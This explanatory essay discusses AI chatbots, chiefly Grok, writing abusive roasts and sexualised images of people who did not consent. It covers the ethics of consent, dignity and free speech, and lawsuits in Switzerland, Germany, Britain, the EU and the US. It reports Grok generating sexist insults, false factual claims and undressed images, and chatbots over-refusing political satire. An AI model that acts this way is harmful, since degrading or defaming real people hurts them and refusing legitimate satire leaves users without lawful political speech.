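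The failure concerns an extreme outcome, so Ford's milder claim about tolerance of harassment could still be true. The men also read the jokes alone on a website, with no group around them whose norms they could infer. Even so, the failure is a reason to be cautious about the older experiments in this field, many of which were done before psychologists routinely registered their plans.

In a more recent experiment with both men and women, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025, *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*) showed 384 people one of two short clips of the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. In one he made fun of women, including with a joke about rape, and in the other he joked about babies on planes and the attacks of 11 September 2001. People in a pilot study had found the clips about equally offensive but only the first sexist, so a difference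 in the results would be due to the sexism rather than bad taste in general.

The sexist clip did not noticeably increase benevolent sexism, the belief that women are weak and need protection. This is weak evidence against prejudiced norm theory, because the theory applies only when the audience accepts the joke as funny, and the pilot group had rated both clips well below the middle of the scale. The sexist clip slightly reduced women's interest in taking a leadership role but did not change men's. Weber and colleagues attribute this to social identity threat, in which people lose interest in a field when they see their group belittled.

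If that result holds, a sexist roast of a woman in politics could discourage other women who read it, even if its target doesn't care. The effect was small and comes from a single experiment, which used a professional comedian and no named victim. But the result is consistent with the HateAid survey, and the experiment assigned participants to clips at random.

This research doesn't apply to every roast. A joke about Musk's posts or someone's gym selfies doesn't belittle a group. Even jokes about politicians as a class don't seem to release prejudice against them. McLatchie and Thomae cite earlier work that found this effect for gay men and Muslims, groups about whom societies are divided, but not for politicians or terrorists. The theory is relevant when a roast mocks a minister for being a woman or a footballer for being black. Models may tend to do this without being told to. In the joke-writing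 experiment by Dogra and colleagues, humour scores rose by up to 7% as the jokes became more stereotyped.

### Whether AI adds to the amount of abuse

Eymann thinks tools like Grok may increase the scale and speed of hate speech, because they can produce in seconds what once took time and effort. *Less Hate Online*, from the University of Zurich's UZH News, calls the overall effect uncertain, since AI also helps detect hateful comments.

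AI clearly increased the number of fake sexualised pictures, since nobody was making them by hand at the rate Grok did around New Year 2026. The case that AI increased the number of written insults is weaker, because those were already easy to write.

Eymann herself quotes a finding that seems to count against her worry. A study by the technical university ETH Zurich and her foundation, published in December 2025, found that 5% of users write 78% of hate speech. Swissinfo's report on the study doesn't name the platform or describe the sample. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found a similar imbalance in news comments. The most active 1% of commenters were more likely to post hateful comments than the next 9%, and the gap between them and inactive users was especially wide under political articles.

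Even if most abuse comes from a few committed people, and effort isn't what holds everyone else back, an AI tool that saves effort could still cause a large increase in abuse if those few people use it. By the Swiss figures, a heavy user writes about 67 times as much hate speech as anyone else. If AI doubled the output of heavy users alone, the total would rise by 78%, compared with 22% if it doubled only everyone else's. The pensioner who asked about Keller-Sutter could belong to either group.

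Applying the Swiss figure to roasts has two further problems. Hate speech usually means attacks on people because of their religion, origin, sex or a similar trait, so a cruel roast about someone's divorce might not count. The figure also describes authors, and Grok's public replies all come from one account, so a study that counted authors would treat thousands of requesters as one very prolific user.

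The low toxicity rate and low view counts in the 2025 samples of Grok's replies suggest that Grok added little abusive text in public. But those samples leave out any text that people copied from a chatbot and posted under their own names. If AI is increasing the amount of written abuse, much of the increase would be in those posts.

The rare roasts that spread may also distort what people believe about one another. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies. According to VICE's *Study Finds the Internet Isn’t Quite as Toxic as Everyone Thinks*, participants guessed that nearly half of Reddit users had posted hateful or aggressive comments, when the real share was just over 3%. Lee and colleagues warn that seeing harmful behaviour online can make people more cynical about society.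 Someone who reads an AI roast with hundreds of thousands of views could easily make the same mistake and conclude that many people wanted it written, when only one person had asked for it.

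## Can it be right to roast someone who has not agreed?

Evidence about harm doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to roast someone who has not agreed. A roast can hurt somebody and still be justified, as a good joke about a bad minister may be, and it can be wrong without hurting anybody, for instance when colleagues pass round a cruel one that its target never sees. People who argue about such roasts mostly appeal to the target's consent, the target's dignity or the public's freedom to ridicule, and these can lead to different verdicts on the same roast.

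### Consent

The consent view starts from the rules of the genre. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Insulting somebody is wrong unless something turns the insult into play.
2. Only the target's agreement can do that.
3. The target of a third-party roast has not agreed.
4. So a third-party roast is just an insult, and it is wrong.

After Chris Rock joked about Jada Pinkett Smith's short hair at the 2022 Oscars, a Minneapolis comic who performs as Sol objected that "Jada didn't consent to people laughing at her disability", according to the Star Tribune's *Has insult comedy gone too far?* People who agree to be roasted also usually get to reply. Level's *How to React When a Roast Turns Racist* traces the roast to "playing the dozens", an older exchange of insults, and says that, given these origins, the target should answer back. Someone roasted by Grok can insult the person who requested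 the roast, or ask Grok to do it, but can't embarrass Grok.

The second premise is too strong, because friends tease each other without asking first. The philosopher David Shoemaker, whose book on wisecracks was reviewed in The Critic, points out that mockery can bond people and help them show affection they find hard to express. Luvell Anderson (2020), in *Roasting Ethics*, proposes that roasts succeed when they draw attention away from a joke's content and towards its form. If that is right, agreement may matter mainly because it helps everyone listen for the wit, and a long friendship could have the same effect. A defender of the consent view can reply that friends have tacitly agreed, which seems fair but wouldn't justify roasting a stranger on X.

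Politicians are a bigger problem for the consent view. Satirists do not ask them for permission, and if they had to, the most powerful people in a country could forbid jokes about themselves. Taking office does not seem to count as consent either. Erdoğan holds office and plainly does not agree to be mocked, and it would be strange to infer that Karin Keller-Sutter accepted sexual insults when she agreed to run the Swiss finance ministry. It is better to give up the second premise for politicians. Satire of a politician, when it is justified, is justified as criticism of somebody with power, whether or not it is also play. The consent view still applies where there is no public conduct to criticise, as in most roasts of private people.

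Even consent is not always enough. PDBY's *Roasting Responsibly* reports Trevor Noah's remark that, at a roast of the comedian Kevin Hart, white comedians' jokes seemed to be about black people as a whole rather than about Hart. Grantland's *The Comedic Circle of Life* recounts a dispute over the removal of jokes about the dead actor Paul Walker from Justin Bieber's roast. Hart and Bieber could consent only for themselves. Likewise, a Liverpool supporter who asked Grok to roast his own club could not have accepted the Hillsborough post on behalf of the bereaved families.

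### Dignity

Agreement matters less if one starts from what a roast implies about its target's place in society. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity and Defamation*, a set of lectures from 2009, defends laws against hate speech on this basis. By dignity he means a person's status as a member of society in good standing, whom others must treat as an equal. Applied to roasts, his argument would be:

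1. Everyone is entitled to that status.
2. Some published words deny it, for example by presenting the members of a group as criminals or as unworthy of equal citizenship.
3. The denial lies in the publication, not in the author's feelings.
4. So publishing such words is wrong even if the author was joking.

The last step extends Waldron, whose examples include racist leaflets and "Christians only" signs, but it follows from the one before. He thinks the term "hate speech" misleads people into looking for a hateful motive, when the damage comes from "visible, public, and semi-permanent announcements". A public reply from Grok fits that description well, but a roast that stays in a private chat hardly does, so the dignity view gives less reason than the consent view to fault requesters who keep their roasts to themselves.

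Waldron also separates dignity from offence. He would protect Muslims against the published claim that they are all terrorists, but he would not protect the Prophet or the Koran from ridicule. By the same reasoning, a vulgar joke about Liverpool's defending is merely offensive, whereas blaming the club's supporters for 97 deaths attacks their standing. Waldron admits the distinction is delicate, because distress, anger and humiliation are usually mixed.

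Keller-Sutter's case shows how easily people confuse bad manners with a denial of equal standing. Her ministry's spokesperson condemned hatred of women, but also said that vulgar insults did not fall under freedom of expression, which in effect places the roast outside political debate. Keller-Sutter herself spoke of defending "decency", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for 'decency' against Grok*. Complaints about vulgarity and indecency concern manners, whereas Waldron's complaint is about standing, which contempt for women attacks. A polite statement that women can't be trusted with public money would deny that a minister is anyone's equal, even though an obscene joke about the budget might not.

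Her office also matters. Waldron accepts that officials need thick skins and that modern governments are strong enough to withstand abuse. He thinks the equal position of minorities is more recent and more fragile. On this reasoning, Keller-Sutter has little claim to protection as a minister but still has a claim as a woman, because sexist contempt for her also applies to women who hold no office and have no spokesperson.

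People often defend a roast by saying it was only a joke. In *Dangerous Jokes*, Claire Horisk rejects the idea that jokes can't hurt anyone, which she calls the "Harmless Fun" thesis. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the thesis seems plausible because people can always blame the trouble on a humourless audience or on the wrong person telling the joke. This excuse is especially weak for a public reply on X, since nobody has chosen the audience.

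The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, raises a more serious objection. He argues that a government must treat every citizen's fate as equally important but private individuals need not, and that living in a just society means "I must accept the right of others to hold me in contempt". This is a powerful argument against hate-speech laws but a much weaker one against the moral claim, because people can have a right to express contempt and still be wrong to do it. A developer that declines to write a sexist roast is also not a government enforcing an opinion.

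It is also doubtful that one roast can lower anybody's standing, which depends on laws, jobs and neighbours as well as words. This doubt seems right for a finance minister. Waldron mostly worries about what people see around them in their daily lives, so the dignity view better explains what is wrong with a steady supply of demeaning roasts than what is wrong with any single one.

Respecting people's dignity may not make comedy much less funny. Shoemaker suggests that mockery works mainly when it picks on something specific to the individual rather than a stereotype, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Wisecracks*. But he also asks whether declaring a group such as disabled people "beyond mockery" excludes them, so barring every joke about a disabled target would be a clumsy way to protect dignity. The test should be whether the joke treats the disability as making the person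 worth less.

### Can a machine that means nothing degrade anyone?

One possible defence of AI roasts is that nobody has insulted the target. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) explain in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that to offend someone's dignity is to deny, often implicitly, that they are a full member of the moral community, the beings who can make claims on one another and answer for what they do. Philosophers typically hold that something outside that community lacks the standing to inflict this offence. Current chatbots are outside it because they have no moral attitudes. It would follow that Grok cannot degrade a minister by roasting them.

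This argument holds if only a person and a machine are involved. But a third-party roast also has a requester, and people trained the system and publish its replies. Van der Rijt and colleagues tell the legend of the emperor Caligula, who wanted to make his horse a consul and have senators heed its advice. The horse did nothing wrong, but the senators had every reason to feel humiliated, because Caligula was using it to humiliate them. The strangers who had Grok undress Julie Yukari after she protested used it in much the same way.

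The case is harder when a requester wants something mild and gets something vile, because no human intended the insult. On Waldron's account, the published words can still do damage, since the damage doesn't depend on a motive. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) likewise say that dehumanisation can lower a person's status inadvertently. Each of them also used the companion chatbot Replika for about two weeks. They caught themselves wondering whether there was intent behind its text, even though they knew there was none, and one briefly suspected it of sarcasm.

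That tendency explains why a target may feel insulted, but it doesn't show that anyone has wronged them, since people can also take offence at a parrot's words. Only someone who could have acted differently can have wronged the target. In the accidental case, that is whoever released a system likely to produce such text, or left the text up after learning of it.

Van der Rijt and colleagues argue that people fail to respect themselves when they treat a chatbot as an equal whose judgments carry authority. They do not apply this to roasts, but a user who takes ChatGPT's account of their failings as a verdict seems to be treating it this way. Someone who takes the roast as a party game probably isn't, since van der Rijt and colleagues see no harm in playfully thanking a toaster. So on this view, a self-roast could be slightly undignified even though the user consented to it.

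### Free speech

Dworkin defended a right to ridicule in The New York Review of Books in 2006, after Danish cartoons of Muhammad had led to violent protests. He argued that a law is legitimate only if it comes from a democratic process, and that a process is not democratic if the government stops anyone from expressing convictions about what the law should be. Ridicule is one way to express them, and rewording it politely changes what it expresses. Dworkin concluded that no one in a democracy, weak or strong, has a right not to be insulted.

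The Future of Free Speech, the Vanderbilt think tank behind the index of that name, applies similar reasoning to AI. Commenting on Keller-Sutter's complaint, its researcher Jordi Calvet-Bademunt told Swissinfo that free speech covers "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements, and that this matters most for speech about politicians. He added that society doesn't have to endorse such statements, and that whether Swiss law protected the one she complained about would depend on its wording.

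The think tank also warns that rules against insult end up protecting the people in power. Its director, Jacob Mchangama, gives examples in *People want AI regulation*, an article for the American free-speech group FIRE. A German court gave an editor a seven-month suspended sentence for sharing a fake picture of the interior minister holding a sign saying she hated freedom of speech. Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would write about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after his government accused the company of breaking the law.

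Nicolas Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want* offers some systematic evidence for this worry. It describes a test in which the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten widely used models for satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and their leaders. The models refused 34% of the requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, including Turkey and China, and 14% of those about five freer countries. The refusals protected powerful people and could restrict users anywhere, since the board sent its requests from Australia. The test shows that refusals can favour the leaders who most need mocking, but it doesn't prove that rules against insult produced the gap. Suzor says that nobody knows the cause, which may be carelessness rather than censorship.

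Dworkin's argument has limits, though. It defends people taking part in political argument, and a roast of a colleague's weight has no bearing on what the law should be. It also concerns what governments may forbid. Dworkin himself thought British and American newspapers had been right, on balance, not to reprint the cartoons, because doing so would probably have led to violence and pain. A person can think nobody should go to prison for a roast and still think the requester shouldn't have asked for it.

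AI developers fall between governments and private critics. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt accept that developers generally have the right to adopt restrictive rules, but argue that their market power gives the public an interest in those rules. Their concern is reasonable for political satire, because millions of people may depend on two or three chatbots. It is less pressing for vulgar insults, because users can write those themselves.

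Some defenders of free speech are also inconsistent. Santoriello (2025), in *Whose Reality?*, studied how "anti-woke" commentators talked about deepfakes between 2018 and 2024. They defended unrestricted speech when the targets were women, minorities or political opponents, but often wanted regulation when they were affected themselves. Their inconsistency doesn't make the argument for free speech any weaker, but it suggests that anyone who calls a roast harmless could test that view by imagining being its target.

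### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

Political mockery is still political mockery when someone gets it from a chatbot with almost no effort. People who send a rude birthday card mean something by it, even though they didn't write it. One might still think that the lack of effort makes a roast worth less as speech, because Dworkin defends the expression of convictions, and a requester who wants to see what Grok will write about a minister may not have any. The lack of effort is a reason to doubt that the requester has thought about the target.

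Scale makes a clearer difference. A comedian who favors jokes about women tells them to one audience at a time, but a developer's choice about such jokes affects every conversation where someone asks for one. This counts against permissive rules and equally against excessive refusal, as the Oversight Board's test shows.

A machine seems neutral, which may make its insults hurt more and can also make the allegations it invents easier to believe. Monti and colleagues cite research in which people thought information from a language model was more accurate when the model gave humanlike cues. This makes invented allegations more serious in an AI roast than in a human one and weakens the excuse that everybody knows a roast is exaggerated.

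Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, distinguishes between a company that lets users post troubling content and one whose own system generates it. She was commenting on leaked rules for Meta's chatbots, which had permitted some racist statements. She told Reuters that the law has no answers yet, but "morally, ethically, and technically, it's clearly a different question", according to Marketing AI Institute's *Meta’s AI Policy Just Crossed a Line*. The article adds that people at Meta wrote those rules and that others who could have removed them did not.

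Douek's distinction seems right. A platform that hosts an insult has failed to remove someone else's words, and it can argue that there are too many posts to check. A developer whose model writes the insult has supplied the words, sometimes including details the requester never mentioned. Similarly, if a customer asked a caricaturist for a humiliating picture of a neighbour, most people would blame both of them, even if the artist claimed to be only providing a service. With Grok's public replies, the same corporate group both generates the insult and publishes it.

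### What people would let AI models say

People outside the United States are also wary of offensive AI content. The polling company YouGov and its partners surveyed 33 countries for The Future of Free Speech (2025) in October 2024. Angele Latham reports a sample of more than 52,000 people, or about 1,600 per country. In every country, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for deepfakes of politicians was even lower, at no more than 38% in any country. In the United States, 53% wanted the government to regulate AI-generated speech, according to Reason's *Survey*. India and Pakistan were among the most permissive countries, according to NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds*.

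The think tank wants looser rules than its respondents do, so it had no motive to exaggerate these results. But the published questions don't mention roasts. People might well allow a written joke about a politician's tax policy, which is neither a deepfake nor an insult to a religion.

People may also accept more from humans than from machines partly because they expect more restraint from a company's service than they would demand by law. A majority of Americans told the think tank that free expression should cover insults to minorities. In another survey, described in the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, only 29% of Americans and 17% of all respondents thought social media users should be allowed to post offensive content criticising certain groups, even though those posts would come from people, not machines. The questions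 and samples differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about different reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. Correcting bias and promoting a better society had less, especially in Germany. If these attitudes carry over to roasts, a rule against believable false allegations would be more popular than a rule against stereotypes, although the dignity view supports both.

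Public support for a rule doesn't make it right, and many people worry about how the government would enforce it. In a FIRE poll from May 2025, 69% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials.

### Where the views agree and part

Once the consent view makes room for satire, all these views allow harsher jokes about a person's use of power than about anything else, because the public has to be able to criticise the people who govern it, and those people can usually answer. This reason does not apply to every public figure. Diogo Jota, for example, was famous but governed nobody. Rival fans could fairly mock a missed chance, but his fame did not justify mocking his death.

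The subject of the joke matters for the same reason. Donald Tusk's record in office is open to ridicule, but his wife is not responsible for it. People who hold the free-speech view would still object to a government drawing this line, because officials would be tempted to classify every embarrassing subject as private. A requester or a developer can draw it with less of that danger, or none.

There is more agreement about truth. Mchangama wants laws against using AI for fraud or harassment, and Waldron models his whole argument on defamation. A target who agrees to absurd made-up claims hasn't agreed that strangers should believe them. But accuracy doesn't make a roast acceptable, since a truthful roast about a neighbour's divorce is crueller than a silly lie about her hat.

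The views disagree most about sexual content when its target is a politician. Under the consent and dignity views, a sexual insult to a minister is wrong, while people who hold the free-speech view are reluctant to make exceptions that her colleagues could later widen. They have less reason to defend sexualised pictures of people who never agreed to them, because it is hard to name a conviction about the law that somebody could express only by making such a picture of Yukari. In *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech*, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact supported making it a priority offence in Britain to create or share such pictures, and argued that the Grok case was about public safety and personal freedom.

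On every view, publishing a roast of a private person makes it worse. Even Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who argue for less restrictive chatbots, accept that social networks may need stricter controls because they distribute content publicly, according to the summary in Jotup's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output*. Publishing a roast of a politician can also do good, since satire that only the requester reads can't hold anyone to account. A chatbot whose roasts stayed private would protect most bereaved families and colleagues, but it would also shield the prime minister from public satire.

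## Who is legally responsible for an abusive roast?

The requester, the company that runs the chatbot, or nobody may be legally responsible, depending on the country and the post. Criminal liability mostly depends on intent to insult or defame the target, and the person with that intent is usually the requester. A company that controls what its system writes and publishes can more easily be held liable under civil law. Courts have only begun to apply either kind of law to chatbots. The case closest to a pure roast is Karin Keller-Sutter's criminal complaint in Switzerland.

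### Keller-Sutter's complaint

The pensioner who had Grok roast Keller-Sutter on 10 March 2026 wrote his request in German. *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (Hirt and Luthi) reports that Grok's reply swore about her and her work, and ended by offering a harsher version or a roast of someone else. The pensioner deleted the exchange by 12 March. He told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that it had been a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do.

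Keller-Sutter filed a complaint for defamation and insult with the Bern public prosecutor. The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026) dates the complaint to 20 March. Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok’s Sexist Outburst* (2026) gives 24 March, citing the Bern attorney-general's office, so the complaint may have taken a few days to arrive. It was filed against "persons unknown" because her office had only the user's online name. He would probably have been easy to identify, since a newspaper had already found and interviewed him.

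She also asked the prosecutor to assess whether X bears responsibility. Her spokesperson told Hirt and Luthi that the people responsible at X might have offered Grok knowing, or even intending, that users could commit offences with it, or that they might have neglected a duty of care.

The Bern prosecutor then opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. Keller-Sutter's office said the prosecutor would decide how the investigation proceeded. No charge, penalty or decision about X seems to have become public by early December 2026. But the case may already be closed, because Swiss prosecutors can end a minor case with a written penalty order and no trial.

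### The Swiss offences

Swiss law divides attacks on a person's honour into insult, defamation and slander, as Carter-Ruck's *International Media Law Guide* explains. Insult needs no factual claim. Article 177 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937; English text from droit-bilingue.ch) defines it as attacking another person's honour in speech, writing, pictures or gestures. The maximum penalty is 90 daily units, and the court sets the value of a unit according to the offender's means.

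Lawbrary's *Swiss Criminal Code* defines defamation as telling a third party that someone has behaved dishonourably, or in some other way that would damage their reputation. Passing on such an accusation also counts. People accused of defamation escape a penalty if they prove that the statement was true or that they had substantial grounds to believe it. They cannot use this defence if they mainly wanted to speak ill of someone and had no public interest or other good reason, especially when the subject is private or family life. A truthful roast about a neighbour's divorce could therefore be a crime in Switzerland. Slander, which is defamation by someone who knows the accusation is false, carries up to three years in prison.

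Insult looks like the easier charge in Keller-Sutter's case. Swiss criminal courts protect a person's reputation as a decent human being, but generally not their reputation for being good at their job. Calling a minister incompetent is therefore lawful, and swearing at her doesn't accuse her of any particular conduct. The sexist abuse could count as insult, however, because it expresses contempt for her as a person.

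Under the insult rule, a court may waive the penalty if the target directly provoked the insult by behaving badly. If the target immediately insulted the offender back, the court may let off one or both of them. These exceptions suit two people shouting at each other, but it is less clear how a court would apply them to a target who replied by asking Grok to roast the original requester.

Switzerland also protects the dead, whose relatives can file a complaint for defamation or slander for up to 30 years after the death. English and American law generally give families no such claim. The parents of someone like Diogo Jota would have to show there that a post defamed them as well as their son.

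### Why lawyers expect the requester to be the defendant

World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* reports that there is no clear case law and that a professor at the University of St Gallen thinks the user is most likely to be prosecuted. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues ‘misogynistic’ Grok* reports that Monika Simmler, who teaches criminal law at the university, sees a good chance of prosecuting people who write such prompts, even if they later delete the posts.

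Intent is probably the main reason. The requester chose the minister and asked for vulgar abuse of her. He did not choose the words, but a man who hires someone to shout obscenities at a neighbour can't easily claim that he intended no insult. The "technical exercise" explanation is also weak, because he could have tested Grok in a private chat. Probably no employee of X or xAI knew about the request before Grok answered it.

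Swiss media law also seems to make the requester responsible. When someone commits an offence by publishing something, the Code normally punishes only the author. If the author can't be identified or brought before a Swiss court, the editor or whoever else is responsible for the publication becomes liable. The penalty is up to three years in prison for intentionally failing to prevent the publication, or a fine for failing through negligence. These penalties may be why Keller-Sutter's office mentioned a duty of care. But if the pensioner counts as the author, prosecutors can pursue him instead.

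It is debatable whether the user who requested the roast counts as the post's author, since Grok wrote it. If a court decided that the post had no human author, liability would pass to the people responsible for publishing it. However, the rule that sets this order was designed for newspapers and broadcasters, which don't usually have a machine writing replies to readers. Prosecutors could instead treat someone at X as an accomplice, but they would have to prove that this person knew enough about the offence to assist it, and a general awareness that Grok could be rude might not be enough.

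### A German court holds xAI to a false statement

The Next Web wrote in April 2026 that no court anywhere had decided whether companies are criminally liable for what their AI tools generate. By then, a German court had ruled provisionally on civil liability.

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to an X user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on public money. According to a copy of an order by LG Hamburg, the city's regional court, the list included Campact, a campaign group, and Grok stated that a high share of the group's funds came from the federal government. The claim was false. Campact obtained a temporary injunction that requires xAI to stop Grok from repeating it, heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports.

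According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court treated the post as a false statement of fact and said that AI authorship made no difference. The court reasoned that readers would be more likely to trust Grok's statements because Grok had described them as based on facts. xAI had to prove that the claim was true but made no submission on the point.

Grok's list was a serious answer about funding, so the order doesn't show how the court would read a roast. Readers expect a roast to exaggerate, but they could still take a specific, believable accusation as fact, particularly from an account whose owner advertises it as truthful. The injunction is also temporary, and the court might have reasoned differently if it had heard arguments from xAI.

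### Jess Asato's claim over Grok images

Asato, a Labour MP, is suing xAI in England over images and a video that users had Grok make of her in January 2026, after she had publicly criticised Musk and Grok. The images showed her in a bikini, and her claim describes the video as showing her being drugged and prepared for a sexual assault. She filed the claim at the High Court on 3 June, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok*. She wants damages and an acknowledgement that the company acted unlawfully.

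In July, the UK MP suing xAI also asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). She argues that the chatbot strips women of their autonomy by letting users manipulate their images without consent, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

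Asato sued for misuse of private information and under data protection law, rather than for defamation. A libel claimant has to show that a publication seriously harmed her reputation, or probably will, and a picture that everybody recognises as fake may not lower anyone's opinion of her. For misuse of private information, a court asks whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weighs her privacy against other people's freedom of expression. Data protection law governs how organisations use information about identifiable people, including photographs.

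Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that xAI, the company that made Grok, became SpaceXAI and is now SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. In a written defence dated 29 October and reported in November, SpaceXSI denies liability. It says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that reasonable viewers would see the remaining ones as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

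This argument has some force, because a fake picture doesn't disclose anything about her body. But in 2006 the English Court of Appeal said in *McKennitt v Ash* that information can be private even if it is false. That case concerned claims in a book that readers might believe, so SpaceXSI can reply that obvious fiction is different. Asato can answer that privacy law also protects people from intrusion. In 2016 the Supreme Court kept an injunction for a celebrity whose story was already widely available online, partly because further publication would still intrude on his family. Someone can experience a sexualised picture as an intrusion without believing it is real, as Julie Yukari did.

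SpaceXSI's other main argument is that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". This argument seems weaker under data protection law, which puts most duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A user decides to ask for a picture of Asato, but the company decides what data the system uses, what it will draw and where the result appears. A court could find that both the user and the company made relevant decisions.

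Asato replied that SpaceXSI "wants to have it both ways". She says the company admits building the model, adding its own graphic details to users' requests, taking images from all over the internet and posting the results through an account it controls. If her summary is accurate, the added details could matter a great deal, because the requester didn't ask for them and they make it harder to describe Grok as a neutral tool.

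The High Court has not ruled on any of this, but a Dutch court has issued an order partly similar to the one Asato wants. Hirt and Luthi report that in March 2026 it ordered xAI not to generate or distribute images that undress people or show them scantily clad in sexualised poses. Asato's order would protect only her, but it would cover manipulated images that aren't sexual. It would also require SpaceXSI to make Grok recognise her, which a general ban on undressing people doesn't require.

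Women have also sued xAI in the United States. In New York, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, accused the company of harassment over sexualised pictures of her, some made from photographs of her as a child. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she alleges xAI failed to remove images after she asked. The company has tried to hold a user responsible. In July 2026 it sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to Claims Journal.

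### What Britain's Online Safety Act requires

An individual claim like Asato's takes years and a lot of money. The Online Safety Act of 2023 instead gives online services duties that Ofcom enforces. As Parliament passed it, the Act covers services on which users can encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. That content includes what a user makes with an automated tool, so the Act covers a public Grok reply on X much as it covers a post that a user writes. Ofcom told companies in an open letter in November 2024 that it would treat AI-generated posts this way.

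In its original form, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to the person using it, unless the bot also searches several websites or can generate pornography. A cruel roast of a colleague could therefore fall outside the Act until the user posted it to a social network.

Services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. They must also give users a way to complain, and protect children from some content that is legal for adults. If a service breaks these rules, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom doesn't award damages or decide whether an individual complaint about a post was justified.

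For adults, these duties depend mostly on whether a post is illegal, and a lot of abuse in roasts isn't. England has no general offence of insult, and Parliament abolished criminal libel in 2009. The Act therefore does more to address sexualised pictures, racial hatred and harassment than a vulgar joke or a false accusation. A bereaved family might have more success asking X to enforce its own rules.

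On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images. As of October, it had not decided whether X had broken the law.

### The European Union's proceedings

The European Commission's case about Grok also concerns how a platform manages risk. The Commission opened the case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026 and has not yet decided it. Swissinfo reports that the Commission suspects Musk's group of failing to assess and reduce the risks of putting Grok on X. The case is chiefly about sexualised images, so it bears more directly on demeaning pictures than on written roasts. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the same law for breaching transparency rules.

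The Digital Services Act leaves each country to define what is illegal. Germany punishes insults, so X might have to act there on a roast that would be lawful in another member state. The Act also shields hosts from liability for information their users provide, if the hosts remove illegal material once they know of it. It is hard to say whether Grok's replies count as information from a user, just as it is hard to say whether the Swiss pensioner was an author.

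French prosecutors are using criminal law instead. The Next Web reports that they searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, in an investigation that had grown to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. Switzerland is outside the EU, so none of this decides Keller-Sutter's complaint.

### Why American law protects most roasts of public figures

Keller-Sutter would almost certainly lose in the United States. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech told Swissinfo that offensive speech about politicians gets more legal protection there, and the leading case was about something very close to a roast.

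In November 1983, the magazine *Hustler* published a parody of drinks advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time". In the parody, the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the bottom said not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the parody as describing real events, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

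In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned a jury's award to the minister Jerry Falwell for emotional distress over a published parody of him. It held that public figures can't recover damages for emotional distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact, made with knowledge that it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was true. American lawyers call this state of mind "actual malice", though it doesn't require spite. The Court refused to let juries punish speech for being outrageous, because jurors would tend to base that judgment on whether they disliked the views expressed. A court would have the same difficulty deciding which AI roasts of politicians went too far.

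The ruling concerned a public figure, so it is less of an obstacle to private people who sue. If a pupil used a chatbot's roast to humiliate a teacher, the teacher could still sue for emotional distress, but would have to prove extreme conduct and severe suffering. Even a private person may lose if the speech concerns a public issue. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a church had picketed near a marine's funeral with hateful signs. The Supreme Court denied damages to the marine's father, largely because the signs addressed public matters.

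Defamation also requires a statement of fact. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion doesn't automatically protect it, since an opinion can imply facts that could be proved false. "In my opinion she took bribes" is still an accusation. But name-calling and obvious exaggeration can't be proved false, so they aren't defamatory, however nasty.

In May 2025, a Georgia court applied these rules to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it made up an allegation that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had embezzled money. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon worked out that the claim was false, and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at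 fault, and that he could not recover damages.

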